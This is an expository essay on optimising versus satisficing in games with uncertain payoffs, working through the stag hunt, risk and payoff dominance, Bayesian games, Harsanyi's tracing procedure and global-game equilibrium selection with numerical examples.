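# Satisficing and optimising in games with uncertain payoffs, and the choice among multiple equilibria

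## Games with uncertain payoffs and more than one equilibrium

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do at once. Most game theorists assume that players optimise, meaning that they choose the action with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1950s the American economist Herbert Simon proposed instead that people satisfice, meaning that they set a standard and accept an action that meets it, without checking whether a better one exists. The two accounts can predict different choices when players do not know exactly what an outcome will pay. The difference also matters when a game has more than one equilibrium, a combination of actions that players would stick to once everybody expected it, because the players then have to arrive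 at the same one.

### The stag hunt

A small game contains most of the difficulty. It comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, where a party of men hunting a deer will succeed only if each keeps to his post, and where any of them will run off after a hare that passes within reach. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, put numbers to the story. Two hunters decide separately what to hunt. Hare pays 3, whatever the other hunter does. Stag pays nothing to a hunter who tries it alone, and an average of 4 to each hunter if both try it. The 4 is an average because two hunters who both keep to their posts may still have a good day or a bad one. For the moment, though, take it as certain. Each hunter then faces these payoffs:

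| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here the best reply to stag is stag (4 against 3), and the best reply to hare is hare (3 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. The hunt has two equilibria in pure strategies, which pick one action for certain: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. It is not an equilibrium for one to hunt stag and the other hare, because the stag hunter would do better to switch.

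One argument for Nash equilibrium, which van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, traces to Nash himself, starts from a theory that tells rational players what to do. If the players know the theory, it must not give any of them a reason to depart from it, so it has to recommend an equilibrium. But the argument assumes that the theory makes only one recommendation, and in the stag hunt both pure equilibria meet this requirement. Refining the definition of equilibrium does not rule out either one. Both are strict, meaning that a hunter who deviated alone would do worse, and van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, point out that strict equilibria survive all the established refinements of Nash's concept.

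A hunter's best choice depends on the probability, p, that the other hunts stag. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is worth hunting only if p is at least 3/4. Skyrms describes two kinds of hunter who would hunt hare. One is a pessimist, who always expects the worst. The other is a cautious hunter who has no idea what the other will do and treats the chances as even, which gives stag an expected payoff of 2. Skyrms writes that the players need "a measure of trust" to hunt stag.

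A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability exactly 3/4 is indifferent between stag and hare. There is therefore also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter picks stag with probability 3/4 and hare with probability 1/4. This equilibrium is poor because each hunter averages 3, the same as hare guarantees, and in three hunts out of eight one of them hunts stag alone. It is also fragile, because a hunter who comes to think the other even slightly more likely than 3/4 to hunt stag will want to hunt stag every time. Most of the debate is about the two pure equilibria.

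The stag hunt's structure also appears outside hunting. Skyrms finds it in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who get nowhere unless both row. Van Damme and Carlsson add the examples of people who take goods to a market and need others to come to trade, and of team members whose effort is wasted unless enough colleagues also make an effort.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book on choosing among equilibria, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria that favour different equilibria in this game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant here because each player gets 4 rather than 3.

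Risk dominance compares what each player loses by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. A hunter who alone deviates from the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who alone deviates from the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. Van Damme gives an equivalent test that is easier to picture. Hare is a hunter's best reply if he thinks the chance that the other will hunt stag is below 3/4, and stag is his best reply if he thinks it is above 3/4. If we plot every pair of beliefs the two hunters might hold as a point in a square, hare is best for both over 9/16 of the area and stag is best for both over 1/16.

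A shared stag would have to yield more than 6 to reverse this. If it yields m, the loss from deserting it is m − 3, which exceeds 3 only when m is above 6. The two criteria disagree when m is between 3 and 6.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule of multiplying losses from a short list of axioms. The most important is best-reply invariance, which requires the rule to select the same equilibrium in any two games with the same best replies. Suppose a landowner fines each hunter 2 whenever the *other* one hunts stag. A hunter can't avoid the fine by changing his own choice, so the best replies and the threshold of 3/4 stay the same, and hare remains risk-dominant. But the stag equilibrium now pays 2 each while the hare equilibrium still pays 3, so hare becomes payoff-dominant as well. Payoff dominance can therefore depend on amounts that a player's own choice doesn't affect, which are irrelevant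 to a hunter who considers only his own best reply.

Van Damme and Carlsson make a similar objection. One defence of the stag equilibrium is that the hunters would persuade each other to choose it if they could talk, and can foresee this without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson think this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one. They also doubt that the equilibrium with the higher payoff is always the natural choice. In their example, you can take a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is payoff-dominant, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. They expect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation. That is a guess about people, and the bet is far more lopsided than the stag hunt, but the example does show that a higher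 payoff is not always enough reason to choose an equilibrium.

### What the hunters may not know

The payoff of a shared stag can also vary. It might be 5 or 3 with equal chances, or 8 or 0 with equal chances, and the mean is 4 either way. How the hunters can respond depends on what they know, and there are three cases to distinguish.

In the simplest case, both hunters know the distribution, and each knows that the other knows it. If they care only about expected payoffs, they can replace the uncertain amount with its mean. This gives the game in the table again, with the same equilibria and threshold, so the uncertainty does not change the coordination problem. The case for optimising depends largely on whether they should care only about expected payoffs.

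That is no longer true when each hunter has a private signal. Suppose each has his own estimate of what a shared stag would pay, which may be off by up to 0.5. A hunter whose estimate is 3.8 knows that the true figure is at least 3.3, so a shared stag would beat a hare. But the other hunter's estimate might be as low as 2.8, and a hunter who expects only about 2.8 from a shared stag will take the hare whatever his partner does. The first hunter has to allow for that. To a lesser degree, so does a hunter whose estimate is 4.5, since his partner's may be 3.8 and his partner may therefore have that worry. Game theorists call a coordination game with slightly different noisy signals a global game. A small doubt about payoffs can have a large effect in such a game, because players with higher estimates have to allow for the doubts of players with lower ones.

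In the remaining case, nobody has a probability distribution over the payoffs. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of research, divide this case in two. Under what they call ambiguity, the decision-maker can list every possible outcome but does not know the probabilities. For example, a hunter knows that a shared stag pays 8, 4 or 0, but not how often it pays each amount. Under what they call uncertainty, the decision-maker cannot even list the outcomes, like a hunter in a strange forest who cannot say what he might meet there. *Satisficing* reports that Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its modern foundation, used planning a picnic as an example of uncertainty and held that his theory should not apply to it. These definitions concern one person choosing alone, but they extend easily to the value of a stag.

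Payoff uncertainty is not knowing what payoff an outcome will bring, while strategic uncertainty is not knowing what the other players will do. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) discusses experiments whose subjects, with minor exceptions, knew the payoffs and were unsure only of what the others would do. These subjects still had a hard problem to solve. Someone who hunts alone and has to choose between two unfamiliar forests faces only payoff uncertainty.

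An optimising hunter combines the two kinds of uncertainty in one inequality. If a shared stag is worth m on average and the other hunter's choice is unrelated to its value, stag is worth hunting when p × m is at least 3. With m at 4, a p of 0.7 is too low (2.8), but with m at 5 the same p is enough (3.5). A hunter can learn about m by counting deer, but p depends on what the other hunter thinks, including what he expects the first hunter to do. When the hunters have private signals, m and p are linked, because a high estimate of the stag's value is also evidence that the other hunter has seen something promising.

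### Simon's model of satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that the optimising account requires too much of people. A chooser would need a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a consistent ranking of all of them, and either certainty about what each action leads to or definite probabilities. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. He meant his model to apply to games as well as individual decisions, and matched its parts to a payoff table like the one above, with actions as rows and outcomes as cells.

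Simon's main simplification was a payoff function with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, divided by the aspiration level. A man selling a house might treat any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. He would presumably prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon argued that he may never face that choice, because offers often come one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Two values may also be a fair approximation to a finer scale of payoffs where extra money brings less and less extra benefit.

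The chooser then examines actions one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. In two positions he tried, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one cut the number of variations he had to examine to fewer than 100.

The aspiration level also changes. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, though he called this a vague principle. This adjustment keeps the search from failing for ever and tends to leave few options that pass. A more persistent chooser may instead keep the level fixed and look for new options.

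In the stag hunt, the procedure favours hare. At an aspiration level of 3, hunting hare is satisfactory because it yields 3 in every case, but hunting stag is not, because it can yield 0. At 3.5 neither is satisfactory, and the level has to fall until hare is. Stag cannot be satisfactory at any level above 0 as long as the hunter thinks they might hunt stag alone, so on this literal reading Simon's satisficer behaves like Skyrms's pessimist.

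The result changes if the hunter assumes the other will cooperate. A stag worth a certain 4 then meets an aspiration level of 3, as does one worth 5 or 3, but one worth 8 or 0 still fails. If both stag and hare meet the level, the hunter chooses whichever he considers first, so if he starts with hare, he gives up the extra 1 from stag. A satisficing hunter doesn't have to search for the best action, but he still needs some expectation about what his partner will do.

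Simon accepted the use of calculation where the information for it exists. In an appendix he worked out the house seller's best acceptance price, which on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on. An optimising calculation can therefore set an aspiration level, but the seller needs nearly complete knowledge of the distribution of future offers to do it. A seller without that knowledge will start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in until he accepts one, "without ever making probability calculations".

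Artinger and colleagues trace the word "satisficing" to a follow-up article published a year later, in 1956, in which Simon showed how an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by using a satisficing strategy suited to its environment. In Simon's account, how well a simple rule works depends on the environment in which someone uses it, and for a player in a game, that environment includes the other players.

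The hunters' problem leaves two questions open. The first is whether a player facing uncertain payoffs should seek the highest expected payoff or accept one that is good enough. The second is how players arrive at the same equilibrium when there is more than one. An optimiser who has worked out the threshold of 3/4 still needs a reason to think the other hunter will meet it, and a satisficer content with 3 may never find out whether the other would have hunted stag.

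## The case for optimising on expected payoffs

The main argument for maximising expected payoffs is about consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the standard version, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it places three conditions on a person's preferences:

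- The person can rank any two prospects, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.
- No prospect is infinitely better than another. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Anyone who prefers P to Q also prefers a gamble between P and R to the same gamble between Q and R.

People who meet these conditions choose as if they had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always took the prospect with the highest average utility. An optimiser can therefore ask a satisficer which condition he wants to give up.

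### Averaging out what nobody knows

Utility doesn't have to rise in step with the amount a player gets. Suppose the payoffs in the stag hunt are kilograms of meat, and each extra kilogram matters less to a hunter than the one before, so that his utility is the square root of the amount. A hare is then worth √3, or about 1.73, and hunting stag alone is still worth 0. Stags that all average 4 kilograms now differ in value:

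| A shared stag yields | Average utility | Chance of a partner needed to make stag worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 2.00 | 0.866 |
| 5 or 3, equally likely | 1.98 | 0.873 |
| 8 or 0, equally likely | 1.41 | no chance is high enough |

The 8-or-0 stag is worth less than a hare even to a hunter who is certain his partner will join him, so hunting it together is not an equilibrium. An optimiser can therefore be very cautious about risk. If the original figures were already utilities, all three stags would be worth 4 and the threshold would stay at 3/4.

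Either way, the hunters still have an ordinary payoff table with one number per player in each cell, provided they assign the same probabilities to the stag's value and choose before they learn it. If they could tell at dawn whether the stag was worth 8 or 0 that day, they would be playing a different game on each kind of day.

Harsanyi (1967) generalised the same step in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. He used each player's own probabilities to average over every feature of the payoffs that no player knows, which left the features that some players know and others don't.

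### Types and the common prior

Private information seemed to lead to an endless chain of guesses. If two players don't know each other's payoffs, player 1 has to form a view of player 2's payoffs, then of what player 2 thinks player 1's payoffs are, then of what player 2 thinks player 1 believes about player 2's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi believed this was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

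Harsanyi's solution was to replace the original game with one that begins with a lottery, which gives each player a type. A type covers both the player's payoffs and his information about the others. Each player sees only his own type, but everyone knows the odds. Harsanyi called these odds the "basic probability distribution", and economists now call them the common prior. A strategy in the new game is a rule that gives a player's action for each type he might be. A Nash equilibrium of the new game is called a Bayesian equilibrium. In it, each player, whatever his type, maximises his expected payoff given the odds and the other players' rules.

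Harsanyi's example was two competing firms that don't know each other's costs. In his model, chance first sets each firm's costs and finances, and then how much each firm learns about the other. He could even treat uncertainty about a rival's available actions as uncertainty about payoffs, because an unavailable action is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the rival would never choose it.

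In one version of the stag hunt, for example, each hunter is either fit or ill, and only he knows which. A shared stag is worth 5 to a fit hunter but only 2 to an ill one, who finds the carrying hard. A hare is worth 3 to both, so an ill hunter always hunts hare. If four hunters in five are fit, and fit hunters hunt stag, a fit hunter who hunts stag gets 5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. His average payoff is 4, which is better than a hare, so the rule "stag if fit, hare if ill" is a Bayesian equilibrium. If only half of all hunters are fit, the average drops to 2.5 and the rule is no longer an equilibrium, even though two fit hunters would both gain from hunting stag together.

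A player's own type can also be evidence about the other player's. Suppose half of all hunters are fit, but illness spreads within villages. Two partners are both fit 40 per cent of the time, both ill 40 per cent, and differ in the remaining 20 per cent. A fit hunter can then infer that his partner is fit with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the rule works again. Players in a global game make the same kind of inference from their own noisy estimates.

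In each of these cases, it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to take hare whatever their type. Harsanyi's method turns payoff uncertainty into averages that an optimiser can work with, but it does not remove strategic uncertainty when there is more than one equilibrium.

### Satisficing as optimising with costs

Optimisers argue that people who take the first acceptable offer may not be counterexamples to the optimising account. Such people may be doing the best they can once we count the time, effort and money that looking further would take.

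In Simon's own example of a house sale, the seller can find his best acceptance prices by working backwards from the last day, if there is one. Suppose he has four days and gets one offer a day, with every amount between $10,000 and $20,000 equally likely. On day 4 he has to take whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on day 3 he should accept $15,000 or more. Half of the possible offers on day 3 meet that price, and those average $17,500. An unsold house on the morning of day 3 is therefore worth (17,500 + 15,000)/2, or $16,250, which is the lowest offer he should accept on day 2. The same calculation gives a minimum of $16,953 for day 1 and an expected sale price of $17,417.

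The man would look like a satisficer to a neighbour, because he starts with an aspiration level of about $17,000, lowers it as the days pass and takes the first offer that meets it.

Search costs have a similar effect when there is no deadline. Suppose each further offer costs the seller $1,250 in advertising and delay. Once he has an offer of $15,000, there is an even chance that the next one will be higher, and a higher offer would exceed it by $2,500 on average. The expected gain from waiting is then $1,250, which equals the cost, so he should accept any offer of $15,000 or more. If each further offer cost only $450, he should hold out for $17,000.

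Thinking takes time and effort too. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) states the idea as a formula for rules of thumb. The value of a rule is

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental effort],

where E stands for an average over what may happen, and the best rule is the one with the highest value among those that a person's brain can carry out. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes this approach, known as resource-rational analysis, as treating limited rationality as "optimality under constraints". On this view satisficing is sometimes the solution to an optimisation problem.

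Simon had considered this argument, and agreed that if we could measure payoffs and the cost of finding new options in the same units, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he objected that people generally don't know these costs. Milton Friedman's well-known defence of optimising models avoids this objection because it requires only that people behave *as if* they had done the calculation. That may be enough for an economist predicting house sales, but it is less help to a seller deciding what price to set.

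### Deciding how long to think

Suppose the seller skips the calculation and holds out for a flat $16,000 on each of the first three days. He can then expect $17,352, only $65 less than with the best prices. If working out the best prices would take an afternoon that he values at more than $65, he should use the flat rule. But he can't know that the difference is $65 until he has worked out the best prices. He could estimate whether the calculation is likely to be worth the trouble, but that takes thought too, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate.

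Treating satisficing as optimising with costs faces a regress objection. *Cognitive Economics*, an economist's blog post, credits John Conlisk with drawing attention to it in 1996 and adds that deciding how long to think is almost always harder than the original decision. Leonard Savage had raised a related worry in the 1960s. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to follow expected utility theory fully, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

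Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, offers the most ambitious reply. He accepts that the usual approach looks inconsistent, because it assumes that people who can't choose the best action can still choose the best way of deciding. In his example, a person can take either $100 or a payment that is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person has all the information needed to work out the payment but doesn't know what it is. They could try a calculator or buy a book of algorithms, but may not know whether either would help. Each way of resolving a doubt raises new doubts, along with new options for resolving them.

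Lipman proves that this list of options eventually stops growing. The proof may need a sequence that continues beyond every finite step, but the theorist follows it, not the person choosing. The finished model contains every option the person perceives, including every way of thinking further, and the person takes the one that seems best.

The proof removes the inconsistency, but "best" now means "best as the person sees it", and Lipman allows that people's perceptions may be "totally inaccurate". A hunter who takes a hare because working out the alternative seems too much trouble is an optimiser in this sense, whatever he has overlooked. Satisficing reduces to optimising only because this definition covers almost any deliberate choice.

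In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that such models describe a problem people actually face, since each further level of deliberation is harder to work out and soon adds little. He also discusses a more modest type of result, in which all deliberation above some level leads to the same action. A person could then take that action without deliberating at higher levels, but only where the result holds. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin starts from the fact that everyone stops deliberating at some point in daily life, and asks what makes it rational to stop.

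Most economists who model the cost of thinking include only one level of it. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites models by Halpern and Pass and by Alaoui and Penta in which an agent weighs the expected improvement in a decision against the cost of reasoning. One defence of stopping there is that people who often face similar decisions may learn by trial and error how much thought to give them. That is plausible for someone who sells houses for a living, but much less so for someone who sells only one. It also implies that something other than optimising, in this case learning, has to end the regress.

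### Knowingly taking less than the best

So far the satisficer has settled for less because finding something better would take too much effort or expense. *We Are Optimizers* calls him an instrumental satisficer, because he uses satisficing as a means to the best feasible result. A genuine satisficer would stop searching even if he had no other use for the time saved. The difference shows when the best option is known and taking it requires no extra effort or expense. Suppose two buyers arrive at the same moment, one offering $16,000 and the other $25,000, and nothing else distinguishes them. An instrumental satisficer takes the $25,000, while a genuine satisficer thinks it can be rational to take the $16,000 because it is enough.

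The philosopher Michael Slote defended choices of this kind. In his Tanner Lectures he rejected the view that people pursuing their own interests must do the best they can for themselves. He didn't call optimising irrational, though he thought it open to criticism on other grounds. In *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote 1984), he and Philip Pettit took opposite sides, and Pettit argued that satisficing is irrational without some special reason for it. David Schmidtz has defended satisficing as a strategy for people with human limitations, but he too thinks that nobody can appropriately choose an option that is worse all things considered. Tucker reports that both sides agree that people who don't know all their options may take the best one they know of, provided it is good enough.

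Michael Byron brought the debate together in a 2004 collection of essays, *Satisficing and Maximizing*. Metapsychology's review of the book picks out three ways in which its contributors try to make sense of choosing less than the best:

- **Incommensurability.** Two options may be so different that neither is better than the other. The chooser then isn't taking less than the best, because there is no best.
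- **Virtue.** Being content with enough may express a virtue such as moderation.
- **Supererogation.** In ethics, a supererogatory act is good but goes beyond duty. Choosing the best might similarly be more than rationality requires.

An optimiser can accept the first of these by dropping the requirement that people be able to rank any two prospects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. He can also accommodate the second. If the seller values moderation, that value belongs in his utility, and the $16,000 sale may have been the better option all along. An optimiser could say the same about any choice, however, which makes this answer less impressive. Only the third defence rejects the optimiser's position outright. It is also the hardest to apply to the two buyers, because if the seller can't name any advantage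 of the lower offer, it's hard to see a reason to accept it.

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, his chapter in the collection, Thomas Hurka argues that satisficing is more appealing for some values than for others. It may seem reasonable that morality doesn't require us to make happy people ecstatic. But Hurka finds it counterintuitive that, if there is a duty to develop one's talents, a Bach or an Einstein could fulfil it by reaching an ordinary standard of achievement, which would take him little effort.

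Even when satisficing is only a means, a sensible method can produce a poor choice. Thorstad imagines a conference visitor who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely acceptable one at nearly $150. In later work, Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". By that standard, the booking would be rational if the method was. Thorstad prefers to judge the method and the choice separately, so the visitor may have searched reasonably and still booked the wrong room.

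In games, a player who settles for less can also reduce another player's payoff. In the original stag hunt, a hunter who is certain that his partner will hunt stag but takes a hare anyway lowers his own payoff by 1 and his partner's from 4 to 0.

### Small worlds and shared beliefs

Savage confined expected utility theory to what he called small worlds, where the chooser can list in advance every relevant state of affairs and what each action would lead to. Artinger and colleagues note that he also excluded problems too large to compute. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, but it has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for anyone to compare. Artinger and colleagues think that simple rules can do better than complex ones outside small worlds, but they accept that where the probabilities are known, optimising sets the standard and satisficing usually does worse. The stag hunt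 with a known distribution is clearly a small world.

The common prior is a separate restriction, because the consistency conditions apply to one person's preferences at a time, and two people can satisfy them while holding very different beliefs. Harsanyi argued for a common prior on the grounds that differences in belief should come from differences in information, which the players' types can represent. In the third part of his work, Harsanyi (1968) recommended assuming a common prior unless there is a special reason not to, and showed how to extend the theory to players whose beliefs don't fit one. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* calls the relation between such equilibria and the theory of subjective probability controversial.

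The assumption matters a good deal to the hunters. Suppose both are fit, but one believes that 80 per cent of hunters are fit and the other believes that only 40 per cent are. The second expects at most 0.4 × 5, or 2, from hunting stag, so he takes a hare. If the first assumes that his partner shares his estimate and will follow the rule "stag if fit", he hunts stag alone and gets nothing, even though each has maximised his expected payoff given his own beliefs.

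## How optimising players might settle on one equilibrium

An optimising hunter who averages over unknown payoffs still faces two equilibria and has no reason to expect either. Several theorists have tried to supply a reason while still assuming that players optimise. Some describe reasoning that every rational player could follow to the same conclusion. Others change what the players know, or what they can see of each other, so that only one equilibrium remains.

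### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would pick exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's structure. Their 1988 book centres on the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi had published in 1975. Crawford describes it as players simulating each other's best replies in their heads and adjusting their expectations until those expectations agree.

The exercise starts from a guess about what each hunter will do. Suppose a hunter thinks the answer will be stag with probability z, and plans to hunt stag only if z is above 3/4. His partner doesn't know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the partner first guesses that the hunter will choose stag with probability 1/4.

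Each hunter then works out his best reply to a mix of his partner's current plan, with weight w, and the starting guess, with weight 1 − w, as w rises gradually from 0 to 1. At w = 0 all the weight is on the starting guess, so stag is worth 4 × 1/4, or 1, and hare is worth 3. Both hunters therefore plan hare. As w rises, each hunter gives more weight to his partner's plan to hunt hare, and the value of stag, 1 − w, falls. At w = 1 the guess has no weight and the two plans are best replies to each other, so the procedure ends at the hare equilibrium. In two-by-two games, the procedure always agrees with the product-of-losses test for risk dominance.

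Now suppose the starting guesses differ for the two hunters, Adam and Ben. The guess is that Adam will hunt stag with probability 0.5 and Ben with probability 0.9. At w = 0 Adam plans stag, which is worth 3.6 to him, and Ben plans hare, because stag is worth only 2 to him. These plans are not an equilibrium, so one hunter has to switch. Because Ben is planning hare, the value of stag to Adam is 3.6 × (1 − w), which drops to 3, the value of hare, when w is 1/6. The value of stag to Ben is 2 + 2w, which doesn't reach 3 until w is 1/2. Adam therefore switches first, and both end up hunting hare.

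If the guess about Adam is 0.72 instead of 0.5, Ben switches first and they both end up hunting stag. At exactly 0.7, both want to switch at the same moment, and the procedure doesn't give a single answer. Harsanyi's logarithmic version breaks such ties by adding a small penalty for giving any action a probability close to zero.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting guess. *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure* (Liu, 2011) proves that every Nash equilibrium has at least one starting guess from which the plain version leads to it. The selected equilibrium is therefore only as convincing as the rule for choosing the guess, and a hunter could reasonably ask why all values of z should be equally likely. *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2022) also points out that, with more than two players, the plain version sometimes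 fails to reach a perfect equilibrium, which is one that still makes sense if every player has a small chance of making a mistake. The variant in that paper is meant to fix this.

In the stag hunt, though, Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects stag by payoff dominance rather than by tracing. It uses risk dominance only when payoff dominance gives no answer. They were uneasy about this. Robert Aumann had argued that talking wouldn't help in a slightly different hunt, where a hare hunter gets 3.5 instead of 3 if his partner hunts stag. Each hunter then wants his partner to hunt stag whatever he plans to do himself, so his promise to hunt stag gives his partner no information about what he will do. Harsanyi and Selten conceded that anyone who expects rational players to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium has to define rationality to include doing so.

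Harsanyi later stopped giving priority to payoff dominance and favoured comparing risks instead. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measured the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. He used these measures to estimate a "theoretical probability" for each equilibrium, and took the equilibrium with the highest probability as the solution.

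### Tracing when players prefer different equilibria

Payoff dominance is no help when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, studied games in which players get something only if they all choose the same action, and may then get different amounts. Each player chooses probabilities for his actions so as to maximise

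λ × (expected payoff) + (sum of the logarithms of the probabilities).

At λ = 0 payoffs don't matter and everyone picks each action equally often. As λ grows, payoffs count for more. With m actions, no player can gain more than (m − 1)/λ by changing strategy. This bound shrinks to zero as λ grows, so the path from the starting point leads to a Nash equilibrium. Dong and Zhang proved that with two players this path leads to the outcome with the largest sum of square-root payoffs, provided that no other outcome ties with it.

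This rule can disagree with other sensible ones. Suppose two players can coordinate on any of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 and 1 | 23 | 22 | 5.69 |
| B | 16 and 4 | 20 | 64 | 6.00 |
| C | 9 and 8 | 17 | 72 | 5.83 |

Equilibrium A has the highest total payoff, but the logarithmic tracing procedure selects B. Risk dominance favours C over both A and B. It compares equilibria by the product of the players' losses from deviating. A player who deviates from any of these equilibria loses his whole payoff, so this product equals the product of the payoffs, which is largest at C.

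With three players, the square-root rule can fail. In Dong and Zhang's example, one outcome pays 16, 1 and 1, and the other pays 4.41 to each player. The square roots add up to 6 for the first outcome and 6.3 for the second, but the path leads to the first. The result also depends on the logarithm, and Dong and Zhang don't get a comparable rule from other ways of smoothing players' choices.

If one player in the table reasons his way to B and the other uses risk dominance and chooses C, both get nothing. A procedure for selecting an equilibrium helps the players only if each expects the other to use it, so they must also coordinate on a procedure.

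### Global games and the threshold of one half

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, avoided the need for an agreed procedure. They asked what optimising players would do if they had almost, but not quite, the same information about the payoffs. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through their example of two people deciding whether to invest. One investor's payoffs are:

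| | The other invests | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | t | t − 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

If both players know t, investing is best when t is above 1 and staying out is best when t is below 0, whatever the other player does. Between 0 and 1 there are two pure equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out.

Suppose that neither investor knows t. Each has a private estimate, x, which equals t plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Before the estimates arrive, every value of t is equally likely. An investor with estimate x expects t to be x on average, and thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below x.

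Suppose both follow the rule "invest if my estimate is above k". An investor whose estimate is exactly k thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that the other's estimate is below k, in which case the other will stay out. The expected payoff from investing is therefore

½ × k + ½ × (k − 1) = k − ½.

At the threshold, investing and staying out must be equally good, so k = ½.

This shows that a threshold of ½ is an equilibrium, but there could still be others. To rule them out, start with the investors whose choice is obvious. Anyone with an estimate below 0 stays out. If σ is 0.1, an investor with an estimate just above 0 therefore thinks there is almost an even chance that the other will stay out, and would lose by investing. This is true of estimates up to about 0.15. But if nobody invests below 0.15, investing also loses money for estimates up to 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36. In general, if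 nobody invests below k, nobody should invest below the x that solves

x = Φ((k − x)/(√2 σ)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. The steps get shorter and approach ½ without passing it.

The same argument works downward from high estimates. Anyone with an estimate above 1 invests, so investing is also right above 0.85, then 0.75, then 0.69, and so on down to ½. The only strategy left is to invest when the estimate is above ½ and not when it is below. A smaller σ means more steps but gives the same cutoff.

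When t is known, a player loses t by deserting a joint investment and 1 − t by investing alone, so investing is risk-dominant if t is above ½. With very small errors, players therefore choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that this holds for two-by-two games generally, however the errors are distributed. Models in which players learn and occasionally make mistakes often favour the same equilibrium, for quite different reasons.

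The unique outcome can be bad for both players. If t is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, neither invests, although each would gain 0.4 if both did. Morris and Shin point out that both players can then be nearly certain that t is above 0.2, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain of it, and so on for any finite number of levels. If it were common knowledge that t was above 0.2, meaning that the levels never ended, it would be rational for both to invest.

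The argument carries over only partly to the stag hunt. Suppose each hunter has a private estimate of what a shared stag is worth, with a very small error. A hunter at the threshold thinks the other will hunt stag with probability one half, so half the stag's value must equal the value of a hare, which puts the threshold at about 6. Two hunters who both value the stag at about 4 will therefore hunt hare. But above 6, the argument doesn't determine what they will do. A lone hunter gets nothing from a stag however large it is, so no estimate makes stag the right choice regardless of the partner, and the reasoning can't start from high estimates and work down. The result requires some possibility, however remote, that each action is best whatever the other player does.

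Crawford thinks that reasoning through all these steps takes far more sophistication than people usually show in experiments. Morris and Shin reply that a player can take a short cut by treating every possible share of others investing, from none to all, as equally likely and choosing the best reply to that. The player doesn't need to know why this works. In the investment game it gives the threshold of ½ straight away, and it works for any number of players if investing pays t − 1 plus the share of others who invest.

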